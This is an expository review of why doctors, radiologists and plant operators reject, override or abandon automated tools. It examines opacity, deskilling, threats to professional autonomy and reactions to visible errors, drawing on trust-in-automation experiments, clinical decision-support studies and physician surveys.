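# Why professionals reject or stop using automated tools: opacity, skill loss, professional autonomy and visible errors

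## What it means for a professional to reject or abandon a tool

Doctors, pilots, plant operators and other skilled workers use automated tools in much of their work, such as autopilots, process controllers, alarms, and software that reads medical images or checks prescriptions. Some decline a tool from the start, some ignore its advice, and some drop it after months or years. They do this even with some tools that would have improved their results. People who write about this usually name four causes: the professional cannot see the tool's reasoning, using it erodes skill, it takes decisions away from the professional, or the professional has seen it fail. A common explanation, which may be right, is that experts abandon tools whose reasoning they cannot see. It makes two claims, that experts abandon such tools and that opacity is the reason, and each needs its own evidence.

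Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, watched radiologists at a large US teaching hospital work with AI tools. One of them, Dr. C, judged each mammogram herself before clicking a button to see the software's results, which were only shapes drawn over the places it classified as malignant. On one mammogram it had marked some calcifications (small deposits of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer) but not others, and Dr. C could not tell why. "They all look identical to me," she said. She and her colleagues spent less than three minutes on the average patient, and they mostly dismissed such marks after a brief look.

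It is unclear whether they were wrong to do so. Published research found that the tool detected malignancies about as well as trained radiologists, but the hospital had no full record of what later happened to its patients. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back because of a spot that the tool had not marked, and a week later a colleague looked at new images and judged the spot benign. The extra visit may have been unnecessary, but only long-term health records could show whether it was.

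### Four behaviours that often pass for one

A professional may refuse a tool at the outset. In *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2025) call a clinician's decision not to start using a tool nonadoption. Researchers measure it by asking people or by counting those who have access and never log in. Neither method distinguishes refusal well from other reasons for not using a tool. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2025) describes how an academic health system introduced software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Of the five reasons listed for clinicians never trying it, only one was reluctance to use AI. Others included owning an Android phone and not knowing that the tool existed. Self-reports can also be wrong because people may not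 know whether they are using AI. Of the 22 eye-care professionals whom Schaffernak and colleagues interviewed, four regularly used a tool without being sure whether it was AI-based.

An override is a decision to go against a tool's recommendation in a single case. Most of the figures on overrides come from clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores, diagnoses or treatment suggestions about a patient. The software logs each response, so overrides are easy to count, but the count depends on the definition. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* counts an override when a doctor leaves the order unchanged after an alert or writes an identical prescription within 48 hours. Its researchers had earlier counted only unchanged orders, but they added the second condition after noticing that many doctors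 who changed an order soon prescribed the same thing again. The response options matter as much as the definition. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), which concerns an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients, 59.6% of 1,243 alerts ended in an override, and the most common reason was "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". A doctor who picks that option has hardly rejected the advice, because she wants a second reading first.

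Professionals can also stop using a tool without deciding against it. To detect this, researchers have to follow the same people over time and choose how long a period of non-use counts as stopping. *GP perspectives on a computer-assisted strategy to support PPI deprescribing* (2026) concerns software that helped general practitioners take patients off acid-suppressing drugs they no longer needed. Most of the doctors stopped using it after the study. Several had learned what it could teach them, and others stopped because of technical problems, for example when nobody reinstalled the software after a licence renewal.

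Surveys that ask only who uses a tool today do not separate people who stopped using it from people who never started. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (2026) separated these groups and found 240 current users, 136 past users and 222 doctors who had never used one. Few people may have abandoned a tool even when most do not use it. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) followed an emergency department network for about a year. At the end, 202 of 414 clinicians were active users, but only 20 had dropped out, and about 91% of those who had ever used the tool still did.

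Formal withdrawal is carried out by an organisation and documented in decisions, contracts and project reports. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes how one large medical centre rolled back a system that produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant on later review. Its replacement issued 75% fewer alerts. An organisation can also keep a technology that its staff rarely use. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) cites a Norwegian audit of remote consultations, which are not an automated tool but illustrate the gap between adoption and use. The audit found that 75% of hospitals had adopted them in principle, but fewer than 1% of outpatient consultations in the specialties concerned took place remotely.

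Abandonment in this report means using a tool for a time and then stopping, whether one person lets it lapse or an organisation withdraws it. A doctor who overrides nine in ten alerts has not abandoned the system, because the doctor still uses it, and neither has a doctor who never opened it.

### When rejection is a mistake

The standard terms for these mistakes date from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people use automation in aircraft and other settings. Disuse is leaving automation unused, or ignoring it, when using it would give better results. Misuse is relying on it when one should not. Lee and See give an example of each in *Trust in automation*. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course,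 and it ran aground. Both errors can occur in the same profession at the same time. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar suggests this is true of radiology: "We're stuck between distrust and dependence".

The words "reject" and "abandon" imply a judgment that depends on comparing the tool with the alternative. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats each use as a choice between an automated and a manual way of doing a task, which a person can get wrong by misjudging the value of either. Rejection is therefore an error only when the tool would have helped. Suppose a doctor is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a tool in 93. She would do worse by always ignoring the tool than by always following it. But the tool still errs in seven cases, and she should override it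 in any of those where her own answer is right. A habit of ignoring a tool should therefore be judged differently from a single override. Hindsight makes a single override harder to judge, since one that turns out badly may have been reasonable given what the doctor knew at the time.

Clinicians may override drug alerts because the alerts are bad, so a high override rate alone is not evidence of disuse. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) gathered 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, checked many of the overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. The share judged appropriate never fell below 63.4% for drug allergy warnings, but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug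 interaction warnings.

Psychologists use "algorithm aversion" for a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that is at least as accurate, and "automation bias" for a tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. Both terms describe a person's inclinations, whereas disuse and misuse describe actions. Lee and See similarly distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An operator can trust a tool and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on.

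### Opacity, skill, authority and the feeling of control

Opacity is the user's practical inability, when using a tool, to see why it gave a particular output. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish this from being unable to evaluate a tool because one does not know its methods, its training and validation data, or its measured performance. Dr. C could have read every published test of the mammography software and still not have known why it marked those calcifications. Conversely, anyone can see why an alarm sounds when a tank passes a set temperature, without knowing whether anyone ever tested that threshold. Test results help a person decide whether to trust a tool in general, while an explanation, meaning information shown with an output to tell the user how the tool reached it, is supposed to help with the case at hand.

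Deskilling is the loss of an ability a person already had, because a tool now does the work that exercised it. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguish it from "upskilling inhibition", in which trainees never acquire the ability because the tool leaves them too little practice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) calls that never-skilling and adds mis-skilling, in which a clinician learns a tool's errors as if they were correct. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* (2026) adopts a looser definition, on which clinicians are deskilled once they have fewer opportunities to exercise a skill. Having fewer opportunities is a likely cause of the loss rather than the loss itself, and by this definition almost any labour-saving tool deskills its users as soon as they start using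 it.

Professional autonomy is the authority of a profession or practitioner to decide how its work is done; in medicine it is usually called clinical autonomy. Sense of agency is the feeling of being the one who causes an action and its effects. A person can lose autonomy, sense of agency or skill without losing the other two. A radiologist whose hospital requires her to accept the software's reading loses autonomy immediately but still has her skill. If she instead relies on the software for years by choice, she keeps her authority but may lose the skill. A pilot watching an autopilot land may feel like a spectator, even though he has the authority to take over and the ability to land the aircraft himself. Autonomy can be judged from rules and job descriptions, and skill can be tested with the tool switched off, but a sense of agency has to be inferred from what people report or from indirect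 measures.

### Four claims and their rivals

The opacity claim is that professionals reject outputs because they cannot see the reasons for them. If so, adding a useful explanation to a tool without changing its accuracy should increase its use. A separate claim is that professionals *ought* to have reasons. *Critical Engagement* (2025) defends this second claim, arguing that doctors who understand how a model reached its recommendation can use it to improve their own judgment. That argument could be sound even if every doctor were content with a tool that explained nothing.

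The claim about skill is that using a tool erodes an ability, and that professionals stop using the tool because they notice or fear this. Evidence for the first part does not establish the second, because people who have lost a skill may well rely more on the tool that replaced it.

According to the autonomy claim, professionals resist a tool because it takes over decisions they regard as theirs, and they would resist it even if they understood its output. Greenhalgh and colleagues include a similar objection in their model of clinicians' resistance to technology, under the heading of compromised professional practice. Their example is "less scope for exercising judgment". The other three objections in the model are to the policy the technology serves, to its clumsiness or unreliability, and to its effect on relations with patients. A doctor who complains about "the system" could be raising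 any of these four objections.

The last claim is that people who see a tool fail turn away from it more than its overall record justifies. Without that qualification, the claim can't be distinguished from the simplest rival explanation, that the tool is not accurate enough. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse and attribute many of them to designers who ignore how rare the condition is. If five patients in 1,000 have a disease, a detector that catches all five but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy patients produces about 50 false alarms and five true ones. A nurse who learns to discount its alarms is not obviously irrational.

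Extra work can also lead professionals to abandon a tool. Clinicians who gave up or only partly used the note-drafting software in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* complained that editing a draft took longer than their old routine, and that drafts were wordy or contained errors. None of the eight reasons listed concerned opacity or loss of skill, but opacity matters less for this software because doctors can check a draft against their own memory of the visit. A better example comes from clinics in Thailand that adopted an AI tool to screen for diabetic eye disease. Schaffernak and colleagues describe how poor internet connections and bad lighting caused delays, and some nurses went back to their former routine. Someone who knew only that nurses had dropped an AI tool might easily have blamed its opacity.

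The last two reasons are liability and cost. A radiologist in the chest department that Lebovitz and colleagues observed worried that "at the end of the day, you're still responsible," but her department kept using its tool. Cost mostly affects organisations, which may drop a product that its users would have kept, or never buy it.

These rival explanations can't always be separated from the four claims. One of Dr. C's colleagues called the mammography software "just another step for me to do". If the software had given a reason she could check in seconds, the step would have been shorter, so opacity may put professionals off a tool by adding to their workload. A study that statistically removes the effect of workload could then remove part of the effect of opacity it set out to find.

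### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of technology use offer possible causes and predictions that follow from each, but they don't identify which cause is at work in a given hospital or cockpit. Surveys and interviews record the reasons people give, which may not be the ones they act on. People's reports can also differ from software logs on plain facts. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), most physicians reported saving hours a week of record-keeping outside clinic time, while the software's logs recorded a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on writing notes. The logs covered only the heaviest users and measured something somewhat different, so the gap is not simply due to physicians exaggerating.

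Experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because the researcher can add an explanation or stage an error while keeping everything else the same. But the tasks are short and usually involve no colleagues or lawsuits, and an hour-long session is too short to observe someone abandoning a tool. Tests of skill compare how well people work without the tool before and after a period of using it. In colonoscopy, the usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Such tests can show a loss of skill, but not whether anyone gave up a tool because of it. They are also scarcer than one would expect from the debate. Of the 22 papers on AI and deskilling in the systematic part of the review by Natali and colleagues, six reported interviews and the other 16 were reviews, essays or opinion pieces.

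Usage records show what thousands of people did, but rarely why. They show whether people were right to do it only if someone links the records to outcomes. Workplace observers can see a radiologist hesitate over a mark and hear what she says about it, but they can cover only a few departments, where time pressure and opacity occur together. Histories of withdrawn systems are the only source that follows abandonment from beginning to end, but budgets, staff and rival products were usually changing in the same years, and the people who explain the failure often had a part in it.

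## Theories of why skilled people stop using automation

Much of the theory comes from laboratory studies of industrial control, in which operators can run a process by hand or leave it to a machine. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that operators compare their trust in the automatic controller with their confidence in their own manual control, and switch to manual when their self-confidence exceeds their trust. If so, skilled operators may turn off a controller they trust fairly well, because they trust themselves more.

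### The pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray studied people running a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurised orange juice. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe the first experiment, published in 1992. The plant had two pumps and a heater, and participants could set each to automatic or manual. They completed 60 trials, including ten for training, over three days and rated their trust after every trial on a ten-point scale. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked properly. The pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40, and trust fell sharply both times.

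A fault reduced trust mostly at once, and the rest of the effect faded over the following trials. Lee and See report that trust fell after a temporary fault and then partly recovered, while with a lasting fault it fell until operators understood what was wrong and learned to work around it. A fault in one controller did not reduce trust in the plant's other controllers. Lee and See suggest that the recovery was incomplete because an operator who has taken over a pump can no longer see how well the automatic controller would run it.

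The evidence that people weigh trust against self-confidence comes from later experiments on the same plant. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments. In the second, a statistical model combined trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias towards manual or automatic control. It accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. A third experiment gave similar results with different faults.

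Those percentages are less impressive than they look. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) reports that use of the automation in that model also depended on how much the person had used it before. People who repeat their past choices are easy to predict. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports that participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control during a session, even after a failure. But the faults it describes also occurred under manual control, so switching to manual would not have fixed them.

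Gao and Lee built this reluctance to switch into the theory. They define an operator's preference for automation as trust minus self-confidence:

*P* = *T* − *S*

An operator using the automation keeps it on until *P* falls below −θ, and an operator working by hand continues until *P* rises above θ, where θ is a threshold set at 0.27. Suppose *P* is trust in the automation minus self-confidence, and an operator using the automation has trust of 0.8 and self-confidence of 0.6. If a fault cuts her trust to 0.5, she keeps the automation on, although she now trusts herself more. She takes over only if her trust falls below 0.33, and then does not turn the automation back on until her trust rises above 0.87, which is higher than the original 0.8. A person who has stopped using a tool may therefore need to trust it more than she did before she will use it again.

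Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people who ran a later version of the plant. These participants mostly spent each four-minute trial entirely in one mode. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation. However, Gao and Lee had chosen some of its settings to fit the same data, so the fit shows that the rule can produce such behaviour but not that people follow it.

Other studies give the idea mixed support. In one that Lee and See describe, a car navigation aid's errors put drivers off more in a city they knew, where they were confident, than in an unfamiliar one. In another, students were more confident than pilots and less willing to hand tasks to automation, which the researchers attributed to the pilots' greater familiarity with automation. The theory does not imply that experts reject tools more than novices do, because experience can raise people's confidence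 in themselves, in the tool, or in both.

One direct test went against the theory. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), 80 students sorted faulty products from sound ones, first alone and then with an aid that was either better or worse at the task than they were. Students who trusted the aid more relied on it more, but their self-confidence made no difference to how much they relied on it. They underused the better aid and made some use of the worse one. The researchers suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate and share the work with it, when they would do better to leave the task to whichever is more accurate. Sharing the work may be easier with an aid that gives advice than with a pump, which is either on automatic or not.

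### A replication that failed in part

Researchers also studied what trust in a machine consists of. Muir had expected it to develop as trust between people supposedly does. An operator would first ask whether the machine behaves consistently (predictability), then whether she can count on it (dependability), and finally whether it will cope with situations she has not yet seen (faith). Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested this on a simulated milk plant and found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, then predictability. They also found that operators used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it did not affect the plant's output.

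Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reprogrammed the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 Japanese students, excluding three from the analysis because their plants crashed. The study did not reproduce the earlier finding about the order in which trust develops. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every point Lee measured, from the first use of the automatic pump to the main experiment. In a further run with engineering students, it was again the best predictor at most points.

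The link between trust and use replicated. Participants tended to leave the pump on automatic for longer when they trusted it more, although the correlation was modest, at 0.31. The effect of small signs of incompetence replicated only in part. An erratic display lowered average trust from about 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale. Errors in the pump's own response had no reliable overall effect, but with nine people in the analysis, Lee could easily have missed one. The participants also used the automatic pump 63.9% of the time, against 11.67% in the original study, perhaps because automation had become more familiar or because they found manual control hard. The theory that users start with blind faith and then lose it has weaker support than readers might expect from how often it is cited, but the link between distrust and manual control matters more for explaining why people stop using tools.

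### What a user can know about a tool

Lee and See divide the grounds for trusting automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it has met the user's goals. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the user is using it for that. The radiologists who could not tell why their mammography software had marked some calcifications and not others knew its purpose and could have looked up its performance, but they did not understand its process.

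A tool's purpose is the same for every case, so it can't help a user decide whether to accept a particular output. If she can't see the tool's process either, she can judge it only by its visible performance, and her trust should rise and fall with the successes and failures she happens to notice. This is the main prediction about opacity that follows from the three bases of trust. Lee and See add that trust is fragile when it rests on a single basis, though the studies they cite for this are about trust between people.

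Users may also draw conclusions from a failure about how the machine works. In the first juice-plant experiment, a fault affected people's ratings of the process more than their ratings of performance or purpose. They seem to have taken the fault as a sign that something was wrong inside the machine, and people who cannot look inside cannot check that suspicion.

A fault may also do more harm if users can't predict it. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one. In Jieun Lee's replication, however, the type of pump error made no reliable difference to overall trust. Predictability could matter because an operator can request less from a pump that always delivers 10% too much, but can't correct for an error that varies at random. An opaque tool's errors may look random even when they follow a rule, such as failing on one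 type of image. A user who knew the rule could distrust the tool on those images and rely on it for the rest.

Gao and Lee treat transparency as the speed at which people learn how capable the automation is. In their model, an operator's belief moves a fraction 1/*b* of the way towards the truth at each step, and *b* is larger when the interface gives her less information. Gao and Lee set *b* at 2 for participants who heard sounds linked to the state of the plant and at 10 for those who heard meaningless noise. After five steps, the first group would have closed 97% of the gap between belief and truth, and the second 41%. Greater transparency should therefore make people quicker both to drop a failing tool and to return to a sound one.

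This need not contradict the prediction that opacity makes trust fragile, because the two ideas concern different kinds of ignorance. Gao and Lee's operators have trouble seeing how well the automation is doing, and an operator who misses a failure has no reason to lose trust. With the kind of opacity that concerns the radiologists, users can see a failure but not its cause, so they may lose too much trust or too little. Whether an explanation would increase use depends on how good the tool is and what the user could already see.

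### Two calculations

Users can misjudge a tool because they see a skewed sample of what it does. For example, designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation so that they miss as few real events as possible.

Suppose that 1% of patients have a condition, and that a detector flags 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients, it flags nine of the 10 who have the condition and 99 of the 990 who do not. Only nine of the 108 alarms, or about 8%, are true, so a nurse who answers them all will meet eleven false alarms for every true one. The detector is correct about 891 of the 892 patients it does not flag, but the nurse is called only to the patients it does flag.

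If half the patients had the condition, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be true. The students in the 2019 experiment had these easier conditions, because half the products they sorted were faulty. Their behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to how staff who face rare events behave.

The nurse still should not ignore the alarms altogether, because each one raises the chance that the patient has the condition from 1% to about 8%. If a check always finds the condition, it is worth making as long as catching one case justifies making 12 checks. Twelve quick looks are clearly justified to catch a dangerous condition, but 12 invasive tests may not be.

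A tool that offers a second opinion poses a different problem, because the user sees when the tool disagrees with her but often never learns who was right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand. Whichever answer is correct, an expert is right 85% of the time and a tool 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The expert is right and the tool wrong in 0.85 × 0.10 = 8.5% of cases, and the tool is right and the expert wrong in 0.15 × 0.90 = 13.5%. They therefore disagree in 22% of cases, and the expert is right in 39% of those (8.5 / 22), so she should defer to the tool when they disagree.

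Now suppose the tool is right only 70% of the time on such cases. Only the expert is right in 0.85 × 0.30 = 25.5% of cases, and only the tool is right in 0.15 × 0.70 = 10.5%. She is therefore right in 71% of their disagreements and should trust her own judgment. Shared errors, such as when a blurred image misleads both, would make disagreements rarer but would not change which of them to believe.

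A tool can be more accurate than an expert overall but less accurate on difficult cases. If it is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of cases and 70% of the time on the difficult remainder, its overall accuracy is 90%, which is what a published test would report. An expert who is right 85% of the time on both kinds of case would therefore do better by always following the tool than by always ignoring it. She would be right 93% of the time if she could recognise the difficult cases and rely on herself for those alone. With an opaque tool, she can't tell which cases those are, so she loses the extra three percentage points.

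If a tool is more accurate than an expert overall, and she can't tell which cases it gets wrong, her best policy is to follow it whenever they disagree. Opacity can therefore explain why she overrides the tool in the wrong cases, but a general refusal to use it needs some further cause, such as a belief that she is more accurate. She might also recognise difficult cases without an explanation from the tool. For example, a radiologist who knows that a tool does badly on scans with metal implants can see the implant herself.

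### Skill that fades when the machine does the work

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a plant can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. These physical skills deteriorate without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore perform like a beginner when taking over, probably when something is wrong and the plant needs better control than usual.

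Automation also weakens operators' knowledge of the plant, because people more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, which someone who takes over in an emergency cannot do. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Researchers have since tried to measure such losses directly, for example in colonoscopy.

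This explains why operators might become worse at manual control, but not why they would reject the automation. Bainbridge offers only one anecdote about that, in which operators at an automated plant took the process off automatic control at night unless managers were there. She connects this with how much skill matters to the person who has it. A skilled operator knows he can take over if necessary, and without that assurance the job is boring but carries a lot of responsibility. Skill also gives him status among his colleagues and outside work. But the night shift may instead have been bored, or may have disliked being told how to run the plant.

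Her argument and Lee and Moray's together imply that deskilling would cause resistance to automation at first and dependence on it later. Operators who still have their skills have good reason for self-confidence, so they should be the most willing to switch the automation off. As their skills fade, their confidence should fall too, and they should rely on the automation more. The exception would be people whose confidence outlasts their ability, who would keep taking over from a machine that now does the job better than they do.

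Bainbridge also described the problem of opacity, long before today's AI tools. If a computer makes decisions by a method or at a speed that operators can't follow, they can't trace its steps to see where they disagree with it. She thought the computer might have to use a method that people could follow, even if another was technically more efficient. Checking would still take effort. She cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made the combined performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions himself and also had to check the computer.

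### Who controls the work

Sociologists of the professions study the user's occupation and who has authority over its work, whereas the theories so far treat the user as an individual with a task to do. In *Profession of Medicine* (1970), Eliot Freidson argued that a profession differs from other occupations in its recognised right to control its own work, including the right to judge whether its members do it properly. In *Professionalism* (2001), he contrasted professional control with a market, where consumers decide what work gets done, and a bureaucracy, where managers decide.

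Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) describes professions as competing for jurisdiction, meaning an accepted claim to deal with a certain kind of problem. Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, treatment and the inference that connects them. A profession's claim depends heavily on inference, because other occupations can more easily take over work that has become routine.

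These ideas suggest that professionals care about which part of their work an automated tool does and who decides how it is used. Doctors might welcome software that drafts notes, because clerical work isn't what makes them doctors. They might accept an opaque program that they are free to ignore, but object to a transparent one that a hospital uses to check whether they followed its advice. An explanation of a tool's reasoning could even increase their resistance, because once the reasoning is written down as steps, a manager can hold doctors to those steps or give the work to lower-paid staff.

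This account does not settle whether the resistance is justified. A profession that defends its discretion may be protecting patients from a crude rule or protecting its own income and standing, and its members may sincerely believe they are doing the first when they are doing the second. The account is also hard to test by studying individuals, because a profession can resist through its associations, training requirements or influence on the law while most of its members use whatever software their workplace provides.

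### Where the predictions differ

Each of these theories can explain why a doctor ignores a tool, so seeing her ignore it does not favour one theory over another. They differ on what would change her behaviour.

Suppose a hospital adds good explanations to a tool without changing its accuracy. If doctors were avoiding the tool because it was opaque, they should now accept more of its correct advice and less of its incorrect advice, so total use could go up or down. If they were defending their authority, the explanations should make little difference as long as the hospital still expects them to comply. Letting them adjust or refuse the output should make a difference, even if their adjustments make the results slightly worse.

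Lee and Moray's theory is the only one here that implies a change in users' opinion of their own ability would be enough to reduce their use of a tool. Someone who learns that her unaided work is better than she thought should rely on the tool less. The theory also implies that people will find it harder to return to a tool that acts for them, like a pump controller, than to one that advises them, because they can keep checking advice without following it.

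If Bainbridge is right, ability should decline over months or years of using automation, and the decline should show when the automation is off. If professionals reject automation because they want to keep their skills, then regular practice by hand or on a simulator should make them more willing to use it. Practice should not have this effect if they reject automation to protect their profession's jurisdiction.

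A visible failure should matter most to users who have nothing else to judge by. Reasonable users should react according to what the failure reveals about the tool's accuracy on similar cases, so a single error after hundreds of successes should change little. Yang and colleagues confirmed in their experiment that failures changed trust more than successes did. This alone does not prove that people overreact, because when a tool is usually right, an error provides more information than another success. Forecasting experiments have tested more directly whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it still outperforms them.

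## What professionals say in surveys and interviews

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* surveyed 1,692 US doctors in January and early February 2026. Over 80% used AI at work, and 88% were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. Together, these figures suggest that fear of skill loss does not generally keep doctors from using AI.

The headline figure of 81% is a little high because it includes the 9% of doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The association showed doctors a list of 17 uses of AI and asked which they currently incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% chose at least one. Use has still grown quickly, from 38% in 2023 and 48% in 2024, though some of the growth may come from changes to the survey, which previously listed 15 uses and counted only completed questionnaires.

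Doctors mostly use AI for reading and paperwork. In 2026, 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024. For each of several kinds of record-keeping, the share was 28% to 30%. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12%. A doctor who lets software suggest her billing codes risks little of her clinical skill, so high overall use is weak evidence about how doctors respond to tools that automate clinical reasoning.

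### Worried users

The association asked doctors how concerned they were that AI would lead to a loss of skills in current students and residents, in colleagues and in themselves. They answered on a scale from 1 (not at all concerned) to 5 (very concerned). Of the 1,163 who replied, 70% chose 4 or 5 for students and residents, 40% for colleagues and 28% for themselves. The 88% figure includes mild concern and is not specific to the doctor's own skills.

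The most common worry is therefore that trainees will never acquire certain skills, which differs from deskilling as this report uses the word. This worry gives an experienced doctor little reason to stop using a tool herself, though she might want to keep it from her residents. Doctors in their first ten years of practice were more likely to worry about their own skills (35%) than those with over 30 years of practice (21%).

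If 72% of doctors use AI and 88% are concerned about skill loss, at least 60% must both use AI and have this concern, assuming that the people who answered the two questions were similar. This broad, mild concern therefore does not stop most doctors from using AI. Doctors who fear for their *own* skills may still avoid it, but the totals can't show whether they do. About 28% had that fear and 28% did not report using AI, so the two groups could be exactly the same people, or every doctor with that fear could be a user.

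Deciding between these possibilities would require comparing AI use among doctors who fear for their own skills with use among those who do not. Even then, it would be hard to tell cause from effect, because a doctor may start to worry only after she notices how often she uses the software. Fear might also affect what she uses AI for. That could explain the low figure for diagnosis, but a simpler explanation is that many specialties have few diagnostic tools.

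A 2026 survey by Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells its own AI decision support product, also found concern about skill loss alongside rising use of AI. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, the company surveyed more than 350 health professionals, and 74% of clinicians said that losing skills would be one of the greatest risks of AI. Nearly three-quarters of doctors used AI at work at least weekly, up from 38% a year earlier, and the share of nurses rose from 46% to 70%. The sample is small and the company benefits if AI appears to be spreading fast, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Clinicians can also consider deskilling a great risk for medicine without expecting to lose their own skills. In the same survey, 73% were somewhat or very confident that they could spot incorrect AI responses.

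*Qualitative study on physicians' acceptance of a clinical decision support system* (2025) reports interviews with doctors who use a tool that recommends treatment for anaemia in dialysis patients. They estimated that they adopted between 50% and 90% of its recommendations. Some worried that depending on the tool would deprive doctors of the chance to develop their own judgment. Yet they also reported adopting recommendations that looked reasonable without going back over the patient's data. This fits Bainbridge's account, in which automation weakens skill and leaves people more dependent, better than the idea that fear of losing skill makes people stop using a tool.

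Fear of losing skill is one reason people give for avoiding AI. In *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption*, Pye, Hazell and colleagues (2026) surveyed 201 psychologists, therapists and trainees in Britain's National Health Service between March and July 2025 about generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. In their clinical role, 41% never used it, compared with 14% in their personal lives. The survey included an open-ended question about why respondents didn't use it at work.

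Of the 146 people who gave reasons, 70 raised ethical concerns, mostly about confidentiality and data protection. The researchers sorted 36 answers under threat to professional identity and 36 under lack of trust. Unfamiliarity with AI was cited by 34 people, practical obstacles such as workplace policies by 31, and a belief that it would not be useful by 26. People could give more than one reason.

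The most prominent theme in the identity category was that relying on AI would leave less practice in clinical judgment and reflection, and so erode those skills. But the category also included people who thought AI threatened the human side of therapy and people who felt that using it would be cheating, so skill loss was a stated reason for at most about a quarter of those who answered. Many of these respondents still used AI. Of the 201 participants, 115 described how they used it in their clinical role, so at least 60 must have answered both that question and the one about why they didn't use it. Their reasons for "not using" AI were reasons for using it less or keeping it out of certain tasks.

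### Perceived threats to autonomy

Research on autonomy has a longer history and a standard questionnaire measure. In 2008, Walter and Lopez proposed that doctors judge a new system partly by whether it threatens their professional autonomy. *Exploring critical factors influencing physicians' acceptance of mobile electronic medical records* (2015) defines this perceived threat as the extent to which professionals believe a system will take away their control over the conditions, procedures or content of their work. A professional can score high on this measure even if the system would leave her free to decide.

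Walter and Lopez built on the technology acceptance model, which holds that people intend to use a technology if they expect it to be useful and easy to use. In their version, according to *Clinician acceptance of complex clinical decision support systems for treatment allocation* (2021), a perceived threat lowers doctors' intention to use a system both directly and by making the system seem less useful. Bhattacherjee and Hikmet (2007) had proposed a related model a year earlier, in which perceived threat makes doctors resist a system. They treated resistance as a separate factor whose effects are not simply the opposite of those of perceived usefulness.

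The second route, in which threat lowers intention by reducing perceived usefulness, affects how to interpret the results. Suppose a one-unit rise in threat lowers perceived usefulness by 0.3, each unit of usefulness raises intention by 0.5, and threat also lowers intention directly by 0.2. The total effect of threat is then −0.2 + (−0.3 × 0.5) = −0.35. A researcher who compares only people with equal usefulness scores will find just the direct effect of −0.2.

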